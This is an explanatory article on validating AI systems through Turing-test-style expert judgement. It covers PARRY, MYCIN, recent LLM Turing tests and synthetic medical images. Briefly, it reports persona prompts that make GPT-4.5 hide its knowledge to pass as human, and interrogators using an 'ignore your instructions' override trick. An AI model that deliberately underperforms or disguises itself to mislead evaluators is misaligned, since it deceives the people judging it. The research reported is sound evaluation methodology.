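# Turing-test-style expert judgement as a way of validating AI systems

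## How Turing's game became a way to validate AI systems

Turing-test-style expert judgement checks an AI system by having experts judge its work alongside work by people, usually without knowing which is which. It suits systems whose output can't be marked against an answer key, such as a treatment plan or a tax opinion. Researchers have used it since the early 1970s, when the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby tried it at Stanford on PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient. It has since spread to medical advice programs, medical images, chatbots and many kinds of professional work. The method is named after a game that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950 for a different purpose.

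### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to settle and replaced it with a question about a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and must decide which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, he gives the woman's part to a man, which brings the game close to the version most people now know, where a judge converses with a person and a machine and has to say which is the machine.

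Turing's rules require the machine to fool as many interrogators as a man would. The often-quoted 30 per cent figure comes from a forecast Turing made, not from the rules. He wrote that he was asking whether one could imagine a computer that would do well in the game, not whether the computers then available would. Somebody deciding whether to install a program in a hospital instead has to judge whether a particular version of an existing program is good enough for a specific job.

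### Validation and verification

Engineers call that problem validation and distinguish it from verification. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, which O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, call "building the system right". Validation checks that the system does what its users need, which they call "building the right system". For some software the gap is small. A compiler, which translates programming code into machine instructions, has a published language standard to meet, and it is invalid if it mistranslates any legal code. A program that advises on tax has no such standard. Knauf, Jantke and colleagues (1998), in *Fundamental Considerations of Competence Assessment for Validation*, explain that the fields where people want AI usually lack an agreed model of the domain from which anyone could write a correct specification.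 A developer can verify every line of such a program and still have built something that gives bad advice.

Validity also depends on the use. Sargent's *Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (2005) defines validation as showing that a model is accurate enough for its intended application within its proper domain, and points out that a model may be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another. *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971) took validating a thing to mean strengthening its acceptability, and asked what is still the right question: "acceptability to whom and as what?"

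### Simulation modellers and expert-system builders

Builders of simulation models, programs that imitate a real operation such as the queue at a bank, took up Turing's game early, when they had few methods for validating their models. According to Sargent and Balci's *History of Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (2017), testing the model had been a recognised step in operations research since the 1940s. But their 1980 bibliography on validation lists only 22 publications up to 1970, compared with 103 from then to 1980. Colby's draft chapter *Validation* (1974) records that people often suggested Turing's test to fill this gap, and cites a 1968 discussion by the psychologist Robert Abelson.

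In Abelson's modified design, which Colby and colleagues quote at length, a judge first tries to tell apart two people who differ in some respect, such as a man and a woman working on the same problem, from their typewritten output. The program then replaces the man without the judge's knowledge. Suppose the judge was right 70 per cent of the time with two people. If the figure rises to 90 per cent with the program, the program is too male, and if it falls to 55 per cent, the program is not male enough. A figure of 67 or 72 per cent is close enough for the program to pass on that one dimension. A builder learns much more from failing this test than from hearing that someone spotted a machine, because the result indicates which way to adjust the program.

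By the time of Sargent's tutorial, the Turing test was a routine entry in the list of validation techniques. Sargent describes it as asking people who know an operation whether they can tell its outputs from the model's, and refers readers to statistical tests that Schruben published for the purpose in 1980. *Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, a set of course slides by Trîmbiţaş (2010), gives an example in which a manager receives ten performance reports, five from the real operation and five that the modeller has made up from simulated data. If the manager picks out a substantial number of the fakes, the modeller asks how and improves the model. If the manager cannot, Trîmbiţaş concludes only that the test gives "no evidence of model inadequacy". This caution is justified, because a manager who knows that five reports are fake and guesses blindly will catch at least four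 of them about one time in ten. Even four catches out of five would therefore miss the usual 5 per cent standard of significance, and a rather poor model could pass.

The test changed meaning when it was applied to expert systems, programs mostly of the 1970s and 1980s that encoded specialists' knowledge in order to give advice. A simulation is meant to resemble something, so it is close to doing its job if people who know the original cannot tell the two apart. Resemblance matters less for an expert system, because its purpose is to give good advice and matching human experts helps only as far as those experts are good at their work. Accordingly, when O'Keefe and O'Leary recommend a Turing test, they mean that an outside expert compares, ranks or criticises the system's results and a human expert's without knowing whose are whose, and no longer has to identify the machine.

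They thought a Turing test was the most appropriate method for many expert systems, especially when the output is hard to score piece by piece or experts disagree. In practice, developers mostly ran the system on cases an expert had already solved and counted how many answers matched. A Turing test takes more expert time, ideally from people who had no part in the development. Comparing a system with several experts at once is awkward, and rewriting all the answers in a common form to hide where they came from is slow. Developers therefore tended to run the Turing test once, shortly before release.

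### Why ask experts at all

If a model produces a number, evaluators can check it directly by subtracting it from the observed number to find the error. O'Keefe and O'Leary contrast this with a written tax plan. Comparing it with another plan takes considerable expertise, and even then the difference between the two may be hard to measure.

Waiting for results does not always help in judging a decision. The outcome of a treatment may take years to appear and depends partly on luck, so a good decision can have a bad outcome. In some fields the decision also changes the outcome. Suppose a bank withdraws its support from a company because the bank's expert predicts that the company will be in a poor state in a year. If the prediction comes true, nobody can tell how much the withdrawal contributed.

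Validating a system against an expert's past decisions assumes that the expert was right. One of the pair had worked on a personnel selection system and found that in some test cases the human had missed or misread something. Where the system decided such a case correctly, counting matches with the human would have marked it wrong. The pair also found professional examinations inadequate, because they test breadth, while the expert systems of the day were deliberately narrow, and because passing shows minimal competence, not expertise. The objection about minimal competence still holds, but the one about breadth is weaker now that general-purpose models cover whole professions.

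Knauf and colleagues put the predicament in formal terms. Write I for the set of possible inputs and O for the set of possible outputs. The behaviour everyone wants is a relation R ⊆ I × O, the set of all pairs (x, y) in which y is an acceptable answer to x. It is a relation and not a function because one input may have several acceptable answers, as most chess positions allow several reasonable moves. Let S be the set of pairs that the system actually produces. A competent system meets two conditions:

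- consistency: S ⊆ R, so every answer it gives is acceptable;
- completeness: S contains at least one answer for every input that R covers.

Nobody can check either condition directly, because nobody has written R down. The experts' combined knowledge, E₁ ∪ … ∪ Eₙ, has to substitute for R, where Eᵢ is what expert i knows.

Substituting the experts' pooled knowledge for R can cause two kinds of error. The panel may reject a good answer that belongs to R because no member knows it. Or the experts may share a mistake, so that their pooled knowledge contains pairs outside R, and accept a bad answer. Knauf and colleagues rule out the second error by requiring an expert's knowledge to lie inside R, but real panels are not guaranteed to meet that requirement. Knauf and colleagues conclude that validation can only certify that a system is at least as competent as a specified team of experts, and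 that the result holds only for those experts, those questions and that way of evaluating the answers.

### The parts of a protocol

The result depends on several parts of the set-up, which are named here in an invented example. A company has built an AI that drafts referral letters, in which a family doctor asks a hospital specialist to see a patient. To validate it, the company collects sixty patient summaries, the cases. One fixed version of the system drafts a letter for each. Ten family doctors write letters for the same sixty patients, and these are the comparators. The judges are six specialists who receive such letters every week and did not help build the system. Each gets twenty letters in the same typeface and in random order. The company also chooses the question it asks them, here "Is this letter acceptable?", and a rule for passing. The AI passes if the share of its letters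 that the specialists accept is no more than five percentage points below the share they accept from the doctors.

| Part | Turing's game | Trîmbiţaş's reports | Referral letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | Whatever the interrogator asks | Performance reports | Sixty patient summaries |
| System | A machine | A simulation model | The drafting program |
| Comparator | A man in the machine's place | The real operation | Letters by ten family doctors |
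| Judges | An interrogator | A manager of the operation | Six specialists |
| Question | Which is the woman? | Which reports are fake? | Is this letter acceptable? |
| Rule for passing | Interrogator errs as often as with a man | Manager cannot consistently tell | Within five points of the doctors |

Each of these choices can determine the result. The range of cases matters more than their number. O'Keefe and O'Leary give the example of a program that predicts bankruptcy. In any one year some 95 to 98 per cent of American firms do not go bankrupt, so a program can classify 95 per cent of firms correctly and still miss every one that fails. Similarly, testing the letter-writing program on sixty patients who all have sore knees would make it look better than it is.

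The choice of comparators needs as much thought. *Validation of Expert Systems*, a paper on a program that helped employees choose a benefits package, compared the program with novices as well as experts. This is sensible because if novices and experts give the same advice, the task involves no expertise for a program to match. The program's recommendations did not differ significantly from the experts'. But the experts agreed closely only on some benefits, such as dental care. On others, such as life insurance, their answers varied so widely that a program can fall within their range without much skill.

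Suppose the specialists accept 51 of the doctors' sixty letters (85 per cent) and 49 of the AI's (about 82 per cent). The AI passes if the rule is that it must do about as well as the doctors. If the rule is that 90 per cent of letters must be acceptable, both the AI and the doctors fail. Sargent wants modellers to state the accuracy they require before development starts, or very soon after. Otherwise, anyone who has already seen the figures can choose a rule that gives the result they want.

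### Three questions for a judge

The wording of the question needs its own discussion because people often report the answer to one question as if it answered another.

Colby's *Validation* uses the term "machine-question" for asking a judge which of two sources is the machine. Colby doubted that this would teach him much about improving his own program, so he had psychiatrists rate how paranoid each patient seemed. A favourable verdict on the machine-question shows that a program resembles a human, faults included. In one of the specimen exchanges in Turing's paper, the respondent is asked to add 34957 to 70764 and, after about thirty seconds, answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. A slow, wrong answer like this does a machine no harm in the imitation game and may well help it, since quick, faultless arithmetic would give it away. It would be a serious fault in a program that works out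 drug doses. A summary by D3 at Harvard of a much larger exercise, with more than 72,000 Turing-like tests of 37 AI models, likewise reports that a system can be wrong and still match human patterns, or be correct and fail to pass as a human.

An acceptability rating judges whether a single answer meets professional standards, regardless of who produced it. The evaluators of MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, gave ratings of this kind. These ratings are much closer to what a user wants to know, but they depend on each judge's own standard, and a lenient panel will accept nearly anything. The same specialists, who did not know who wrote each answer, gave the doctors 85 per cent, and the AI's 82 per cent means little without that comparison.

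In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same case and picks the better one. This method doesn't require anyone to agree on a standard beforehand, and it can reveal differences that a yes-or-no rating would hide, but it cannot show that either answer is good.

The referral letters show how widely these verdicts can differ. One AI might write letters that are fuller and tidier than any a busy doctor writes. Specialists would spot them at once, but would accept nearly all of them and prefer them to the doctors' letters. Another program, trained on old letters, might often leave out the patient's current medicines because the doctors often did. Specialists would be unable to tell its letters from a doctor's and would have no preference between them, and a strict specialist would reject both. The second program is worse, but it is the one a company could truthfully advertise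 with the claim that "specialists could not distinguish our letters from those of real doctors".

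## Asking experts to tell the machine from the human

A company that advertises its letters as indistinguishable from a doctor's leaves its customers to complete an argument:

1. Experts would notice any difference that matters between the program's work and a person's.
2. These experts noticed no difference.
3. So the program is as good as the people it imitates.

Colby and Hilf (1972) argued in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* that if expert judges cannot tell a simulation from the real thing, the simulation is successful, "at least to the degree measured by the indistinguishability tests ...".

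The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The second premise is just the test result, subject to sampling error. The first is much harder to establish. A panel that misses differences reaches the same verdict as a panel that has no differences to find, so separate evidence is needed to tell which kind of panel it was. Colby's group at Stanford produced some of the most useful evidence of this kind while validating PARRY.

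### Rating PARRY

PARRY simulated a paranoid patient in a first interview with a psychiatrist. As Colby and Hilf describe it, the program compared each typed sentence with stored word patterns and classed it as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. "You belong in a hospital", for example, counted as an attempt at subjugation. Malevolent sentences raised variables that stood for fear, anger and mistrust, and the program then picked a prewritten reply to suit the topic and the current values of those variables. PARRY had a weak version, in which the patient was suspicious but not deluded, and a strong version, in which the variables started higher and rose faster and the patient had a delusion about the Mafia.

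Colby and colleagues first reported their rating study in 1971, and *Validation* gives the details. Eight experienced psychiatrists each interviewed two patients by teletype, one real and the other PARRY. Half of them interviewed PARRY first. They believed the teletype was there to remove tone of voice and facial expression. Nobody told them until afterwards that one patient might be a program, although some suspected it. After every reply, they rated from 0 to 9 how paranoid the reply was and how paranoid the patient seemed so far.

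The group then mailed transcripts to 105 psychiatrists picked at random from a professional directory, and 33 sent back usable ratings. Each of them rated an interview with PARRY, an interview with a paranoid patient by the psychiatrist who had interviewed PARRY, and an interview by someone else with a patient who was not paranoid. The group included the third interview to check whether psychiatrists would find anybody paranoid over a teletype. They did not, as nearly all the ratings for the patients who were not paranoid were zero.

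Of the 41 judges, including both interviewers and readers, 20 gave the paranoid patient the higher final rating, 15 gave it to PARRY and 6 gave a tie. *Validation* takes this as support for the simulation, because 15 is not far from half of the 35 judges who did not give a tie. It also reports that judges rated the strong version of PARRY as more paranoid than the patients and the weak version as less paranoid.

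The second finding is the better evidence, since it shows that changing the program's settings moved the ratings in the direction the theory predicted. But it also undermines the first. For each judge, the group calculated a score comparing the ratings of PARRY's replies with the ratings of the patient's. If PARRY and the patients had been indistinguishable, these scores would have averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The average was close to 0, but the standard deviation was 1.68, mainly because of the contrast between the two versions. One version was too paranoid and the other not paranoid enough, so their scores roughly cancelled out when pooled.

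Only three paranoid patients took part, and one of them sat for six of the interviews, so the human in the comparison was usually the same person. An assistant also helped PARRY by retyping any misspelt sentences from the psychiatrists before passing them on, because small typing errors could disrupt the program.

### The machine question and RANDOM-PARRY

None of these judges had to say which patient was the machine. Colleagues in artificial intelligence wondered whether psychiatrists could tell, so the group mailed pairs of transcripts to another 100 psychiatrists and told them that one transcript in each pair came from a program. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. Because critics might object that psychiatrists know nothing about computers, the group also sent the same pairs to 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery, and 32 of the 67 who replied were right. Both results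 are close to chance, though samples of this size leave a wide margin of error.

The group then built RANDOM-PARRY, which could not be a good simulation because it chose among PARRY's replies at random, whatever the interviewer had typed. Two psychiatrists interviewed it, and the group mailed the transcripts, paired with transcripts of real patients, to 200 more psychiatrists. Of the 69 who judged which transcript came from the machine, 34 were right and 35 were wrong.

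RANDOM-PARRY was a negative control, a deliberately bad system included to see whether the judges would reject it, and they did not. Colby concludes in *Validation* that when a poor model passes a test, the test is probably weak. The earlier results also lose most of their value, because PARRY had done no better on the machine question than a program that ignored everything said to it.

Comments that interviewers recorded in the first study while talking to the ordinary PARRY suggest why psychiatrists would accept such a patient. One interviewer asked whether the patient had been trying to avoid the underworld, and PARRY replied that no one has any power over gangsters. The interviewer noticed that this did not follow, and suggested that the patient had become so defensive that he had decided not to answer directly. When PARRY answered another question with a question, he called it evasiveness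 and "pretty characteristic" of paranoia. He had noticed the program's failures, but his training gave him a medical explanation for them that a layperson might not have had.

An expert can notice a difference and still not treat it as a sign of the machine. The risk is greatest when the people in the comparison are expected to behave oddly, but Colby (1974), in *Ten Criticisms of PARRY*, thought the problem was more general. He wrote that nobody had worked out what distinguishes human behaviour over a teletype, and so "almost anything is accepted as being human".

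### Asking about dimensions instead

Colby's remedy was to ask a different question, which Colby and Hilf (1973) call the "dimension question" in *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*. They posted paired transcripts to 400 psychiatrists and asked each to rate every reply on four of twelve qualities that psychiatrists commonly use to assess patients, such as thought disorder, delusions and mistrust.

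PARRY differed significantly from the patients on seven of the twelve dimensions. It scored about two points higher on mistrust but lower on delusions (1.51 against the patients' 3.06). It also seemed to understand less of what the interviewer said. A builder could use these differences to improve PARRY by giving it better language comprehension and more delusions, and by toning down its mistrust.

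The same method detected RANDOM-PARRY. The psychiatrists who received its transcripts were asked both questions, and those who rated thought disorder gave it 5.94 on average, compared with 2.99 for the patients. PARRY's score was 3.78. The transcripts therefore contained evidence against the random program, and the psychiatrists responded to it when asked about thought disorder, but they didn't use it to work out which patient was the machine.

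Some of the results are less impressive than Colby and Hilf make them sound. They conclude that PARRY performed significantly better than the random version, but their own figures show no significant difference between the two programs in language comprehension, the rating that comes closest to measuring whether the program followed the conversation. The psychiatrists also did not agree with one another to a significant degree about mania or depression, so PARRY's match with the patients on those ratings means little. The dimension question also depends on someone thinking of the right dimensions.

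Scoring specific abilities lets a builder measure progress. Colby reports that a later version of PARRY scored 5.48 for language comprehension, up from 5.25, while patients scored 7.42. Asking judges to identify the machine could not have revealed the improvement or the remaining gap, because they already did no better than chance when the program's replies were random.

Colby nevertheless kept the original argument. In the abstract of *Modeling a paranoid mind* (1981), he counts the simulation a success because clinicians could not tell it from a patient. He claims this success only "at the input-output level", meaning that the program may work quite differently inside.

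### Reading a transcript or asking the questions

The psychiatrists and computer scientists who answered the machine question were all reading someone else's interview, so they could not follow up a strange reply or ask about anything the interviewer had left out. Colby and Hilf had not told the interviewers about the program, so that they would not ask "irrelevant questions". Such questions were the most likely to expose PARRY, which knew very little outside its role. Colby and Hilf conceded that PARRY would fail if people expert in both psychiatry and computing conducted the interviews.

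Later proposals had experts ask the questions. In 2003 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, suggested limiting Turing's game to a single professional field. A member of one of the US national academies questions two hidden players about the judge's own subject, setting problems and asking for explanations as they would with a colleague. One player is a leading scientist in that subject and the other is a program, and the program passes if the judge does no better than chance at telling them apart. This is far closer to a test of professional competence than casual conversation is, because an expert can keep questioning a weak explanation until its flaws show.

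The length of the interview also matters. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and they wrote unusually demanding rules for it. Three judges each interview three people and one program by text, spending two hours on each. The program must convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the program's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. The ranking makes it harder for a program to win just because lenient judges call everyone human.

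The best-known recent experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), used short live conversations with non-expert interrogators. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program side by side for up to five minutes and then chose which was human. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

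| Program | Instructions | Share of games in which the interrogator chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Adopt a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Adopt a persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Minimal | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 36% |
| ELIZA | None (fixed rules) | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 21% |

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, for the same reason that Colby's group built RANDOM-PARRY, which was to check whether judges could spot a bad system. This time the judges mostly did. GPT-4.5's success is therefore unlikely to be explained by random guessing, which also would not have led interrogators to choose the program over the real person in nearly three out of four games.

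The table makes no sense as a measure of competence. GPT-4o, a language model that can write code and answer medical questions, did no better than ELIZA, which can do neither. GPT-4.5's score doubled when only its instructions changed. The new instructions had it play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who mostly wrote fewer than five words at a time and left the full stop off the end of a sentence. If anything, this persona hid what the model could do.

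The interrogators' tactics help explain this. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They were most often right when they typed something bizarre or tried a known trick for overriding a chatbot's instructions, such as telling it to ignore them, but few did either. When they gave reasons, they mentioned style and the flow of the conversation far more than knowledge, and some judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

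Follow-up work has focused on how far the result holds under other conditions. *Who are you?* (2026) calls the effect "strongly prompt-dependent" and cites an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which the best GPT-4 prompt passed 49.7 per cent of the time. Judges in that experiment identified real people as human only 66 per cent of the time. After a language model passed the three-party test in Finland, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) asked whether the same model would pass in other social settings. There was already a hint that it might not, since LLaMa with its persona beat its human rivals in 65 per cent of games on Prolific but in only 45 per cent among the undergraduates, who could ask each other about campus life.

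Jones and Bergen's survey found no consistent link between an interrogator's accuracy and how much they knew about language models or how often they used chatbots. This is some evidence against assuming that experts would do better, but it isn't a test of experts. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting specialists in AI or psychology to see whether anyone can reliably tell the machine from the human.

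Other experiments suggest that judges do worse when they read a conversation instead of asking the questions themselves. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), people who had conducted live conversations identified their partners correctly 64.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 read a sample of the same conversations and were correct 36.4 and 31.4 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Because these readers were machines, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading. However, the human readers tended to be less accurate on longer transcripts. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people read AI-written group discussions, and length had no significant overall effect. These results suggest that more text doesn't make up for being unable to choose the questions.

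This limits what researchers can do with stored conversations. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), for example, reuses 557 pairs of dialogues from Jones and Bergen's experiment to test AI judges. Fixed transcripts make judges easier to compare because they all see the same evidence, but a judge can't type something bizarre and see the response.

### Differences that are there but go unread

Even when asked the right question, judges may fail to tell the machine's answers from people's for two reasons. The answers may be so alike that no judge could do better than chance, or the text may contain differences that the judges miss. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, designed an experiment to distinguish between these explanations.

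The researchers collected answers from people and from GPT-4 or GPT-5 to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. Each of 3,824 people then saw one story with one human answer and one AI answer. Some had to pick out the human's answer and others the AI's. The researchers also trained a simple statistical model to identify whether a person or an AI wrote an answer from twelve features of the text, including its length, punctuation and typing errors.

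The statistical model was right 98 per cent of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5 per cent for GPT-5, so the text contained detectable differences between human and AI answers. People were much worse at detecting them. On a sensitivity scale where 0 means guessing, they scored 1.10 at picking out the human answer against GPT-4 and only 0.27 against GPT-5. GPT-5 scored about 2 when it judged the same kind of pairs. People seem to have done worse against GPT-5 partly because they kept treating long answers as a sign of AI. That had worked for GPT-4, but GPT-5's answers were no longer unusually long and instead differed from human answers in their denser punctuation and fewer typing errors.

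The wording of the question also mattered. People facing GPT-5 scored 0.77 when asked to find the AI's answer but 0.27 when asked to find the human's, even though the two tasks are logically the same when there are only two answers. A tester could make a program look more human by asking people to find the human's answer.

These results show that human and machine writing can differ even when readers can't tell them apart, but they don't show that readers miss anything important. Zhao and colleagues kept only correct answers so that nobody could identify the machine by its mistakes, and the density of commas doesn't matter to a patient. The readers were also members of the public. Finding out whether specialists miss differences that matter to their own work requires a different kind of test.

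### Radiologists and synthetic X-rays

Developers who want to train software to detect a condition may not have enough X-rays that show it, so some generate artificial ones. Schuit, Parra and Besa (2025), in *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays*, showed three radiologists pairs of chest X-rays, one real and one synthetic, and asked which was synthetic. The radiologists could say that they didn't know, and did so in 41.8 per cent of cases. When they chose, they were right 50.4 per cent of the time.

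These images pass by the standard of the indistinguishability argument, but the overall figure includes some fakes that were easy to spot. The synthetic images came from a GAN, which is an older type of generator, and a diffusion model, which builds a picture by gradually removing noise. When the diffusion model generated an X-ray without lung opacity (hazy patches in the lungs), radiologists who made a choice identified the fake 80 per cent of the time. Many of these fakes cut off part of the lungs.

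The two trainees on the panel mistook real X-rays for synthetic ones because they did not recognise pacemakers, surgical clips and other devices in the patients' chests. Their colleague, with 13 years' experience, did not make this mistake. An average near 50 per cent can therefore include both skilled detection and errors caused by lack of knowledge, which partly cancel out.

In a second task, the radiologists said whether each image showed the condition on its label. They saw lung opacity in 42 per cent of the real images labelled as showing it, 27 per cent of the diffusion model's and only 7 per cent of the GAN's. Software trained on those GAN images would learn to call healthy-looking lungs diseased. An image can therefore pass as a real X-ray and still be useless for its intended purpose, and asking experts only whether it is real would not reveal the problem.

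The 42 per cent for real images suggests a problem with the test itself. The images were 256 pixels on each side, while radiologists normally work with more than a thousand, and the judges couldn't adjust the contrast as they would in a hospital. A test that relies on expert judgement has to let the experts examine the material properly.

### Spotting a machine that does its job

A judge can also correctly identify the machine's work without finding anything wrong with it. For example, a judge might recognise a machine-written referral letter only because its punctuation is perfect.

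*SurgRFO* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a real example of such a test. The team generated X-rays of patients with a surgical sponge or a fragment of needle left inside them, an accident so rare that 18 years of records from two health systems yielded fewer than 200 usable cases. Two radiologists rated the real and synthetic images similarly for quality. But when they were asked which images were synthetic, one mistook only 30 per cent of the synthetic images for real ones, and the other only 25 per cent. Their confidence had little relation to whether they were right.

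Yet the images worked as intended. One detection program trained only on real X-rays missed 79 per cent of the real cases in the test. After training with 2,000 synthetic images as well, it missed 33 per cent. Rejecting the images because radiologists could spot most of them would have lost that improvement.

Judges may also identify a machine because it performs better than a person. One of the most reliable reasons Jones and Bergen's interrogators gave for a correct verdict was that the human did not know something any AI would know. Feigenbaum's test has the same weakness, since a flawless solution to a hard problem within seconds would suggest that it came from the program.

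A developer who wants judges to mistake a program for a human has a reason to make the program worse. Jones and Bergen delayed each message by about a third of a second per character to imitate typing, and their persona instructions told the model to leave out apostrophes and not to pretend to have wide knowledge. Those instructions made GPT-4.5 more convincing as a human than the people it competed with.

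## Asking experts whether the work is acceptable or better

Judges who rate a piece of work do not have to guess whether a person or a program produced it, so a developer gains nothing by making the program clumsier. The judges do not even need to know that a machine took part.

Experts who rate acceptability judge the work against an absolute standard, a level it must reach no matter who else attempts the case. Experts who make a pairwise comparison use a relative standard, which is somebody else's work on the same case. A program's work can therefore be judged better than a person's when both are unacceptable, or worse when it is acceptable.

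### Ten patients with meningitis

Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested it on acute meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. The program had to choose drugs before the laboratory had identified the organism causing the infection. A doctor in that position tries to cover every likely organism without adding drugs that may do harm, and specialists disagree about how to balance coverage against harm.

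A physician who did not know how MYCIN handled meningitis picked ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. The set had to include at least one case each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, and no more than three could be viral. The team wrote a detailed summary of each patient up to the point of treatment, then ran MYCIN, unchanged, on the summaries alone.

Eight people at Stanford who had no connection with the project prescribed treatment based on the same summaries. Five were faculty specialists in infectious diseases, and the others were a research fellow in the field, a resident (a doctor still in training) and a medical student. They could consult any book and take as long as they liked. With MYCIN's advice and the treatment the county hospital had given, there were ten prescriptions for each patient.

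The judges were eight specialists from other institutions who had published on treating meningitis. They received the prescriptions in random order and in a common format, and nobody told them that one of the prescribers was a computer. For each patient, they wrote down the treatment they would choose and then classed each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. Eight judges rating ten prescribers on ten patients gave 800 verdicts.

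The judges therefore applied an absolute standard to all ten prescribers. The comparison between MYCIN and the doctors came afterwards, from those results. The table counts the first two categories together as acceptable.

| Prescriber | Acceptable verdicts (of 80) | Cases accepted by at least five judges (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
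| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| County hospital | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, at 65 per cent, and the five faculty members averaged 55.5 per cent. The student scored lowest by a wide margin, so the judges could at least tell a beginner's prescriptions from a specialist's. This is reassuring, because Colby's psychiatrists had failed to pick out a program that answered at random.

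MYCIN beat the best faculty member by only two verdicts out of eighty. Yu and colleagues found a significant difference among the ten prescribers as a group, but their published figures imply that two prescribers had to be roughly 28 percentage points apart for their pairwise test to find a significant difference. By that threshold, MYCIN differed significantly from the student but not from any of the doctors. The study gives no reason to rank MYCIN below Stanford's specialists, but it is too small to show that MYCIN was better.

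### Why effective treatment and acceptable treatment differ

The last column of the table uses a measure that did not depend on the judges' opinion. Once the laboratory had identified the organism, the researchers could check whether each prescription would have worked against it. All of MYCIN's prescriptions would have worked, as would all of those from three faculty members and the county hospital.

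The other five prescribers made seven errors between them. All five missed the same case of tuberculous meningitis, prescribing either drugs that do not work against tuberculosis or no drugs at all. The student also gave nothing to a patient with meningococcal meningitis and too little of a single drug to a patient with a fungal infection.

The judges' ratings and the count of missed organisms rank people quite differently. The two faculty members whom the judges rated highest both missed the tuberculosis, while the one they rated lowest missed nothing. This can happen because the count is made with hindsight and measures whether the drugs would have worked on the infection the patient turned out to have. The judges were assessing whether the choice was sensible when several infections were still possible.

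Judges can therefore reject an effective prescription. MYCIN did not get majority approval in three cases, and in all three it had prescribed penicillin alone, which would have covered the organism. In the meningococcal case, four judges had also chosen penicillin, but the other four wanted a second drug until the organism was known and rejected MYCIN's advice. In the other two cases, most judges had chosen a combination of drugs.

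Counting missed organisms also rewards doctors for prescribing too much. The county hospital missed nothing, but it gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. Extra drugs can harm the patient and make room for new infections, though a doctor can stop the extra drugs once the laboratory results arrive. A panel can weigh these harms, which a count of missed organisms leaves out. But a panel's opinion doesn't guarantee that a dangerous omission will be caught. In one case, two of the eight judges rejected MYCIN's choice of drugs against tuberculosis, though most of the other judges supported it.

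### A target that the experts could not reach

MYCIN had received an approval rate of about 75 per cent in two earlier studies, in which the judges knew they were assessing a computer. This disappointed its developers, who recall in *The Problem of Evaluation*, a later chapter on the project, that they had wanted a majority of experts to approve the program's advice in at least 90 per cent of cases before any clinic used it. They did not know whether a human specialist could score that well.

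The meningitis study suggested that no expert could meet a 90 per cent target. No faculty member won majority approval in more than five of the ten cases, and the highest score overall was seven, so the target would have barred every one of the Stanford specialists from treating meningitis. The developers concluded that it had probably been unrealistic because it allowed too little for disagreement among experts. In their chapter they put the faculty's ratings at 70 to 80 per cent at best. Every faculty score in the published table is lower than that, which strengthens their argument.

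A further analysis in the same chapter evaluated the judges' own recommendations. Most of these matched one of the ten prescriptions, so the other judges had in effect already rated them. The judges' recommendations won approval about 70 per cent of the time. Half of the judges scored higher than MYCIN, so the program would have ranked near the middle if it had been compared with them. The judges' scores may be too high, since they could have looked through the ten prescriptions before writing down their own choices.

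Human scores are needed to interpret an approval rate, but they are not a good target in themselves. Five of the ten prescribers missed a treatable case of tuberculosis, and four of those five were doctors. A program that only matched this group would have had an even chance of missing it too. A hospital could reasonably demand that a program never miss tuberculosis, even though its own doctors sometimes do.

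### Choosing the better piece of work

MYCIN's judges rated each prescription against their own standard. In many recent studies, judges instead choose between two pieces of work. The best-known example for office work is OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an engineering design.

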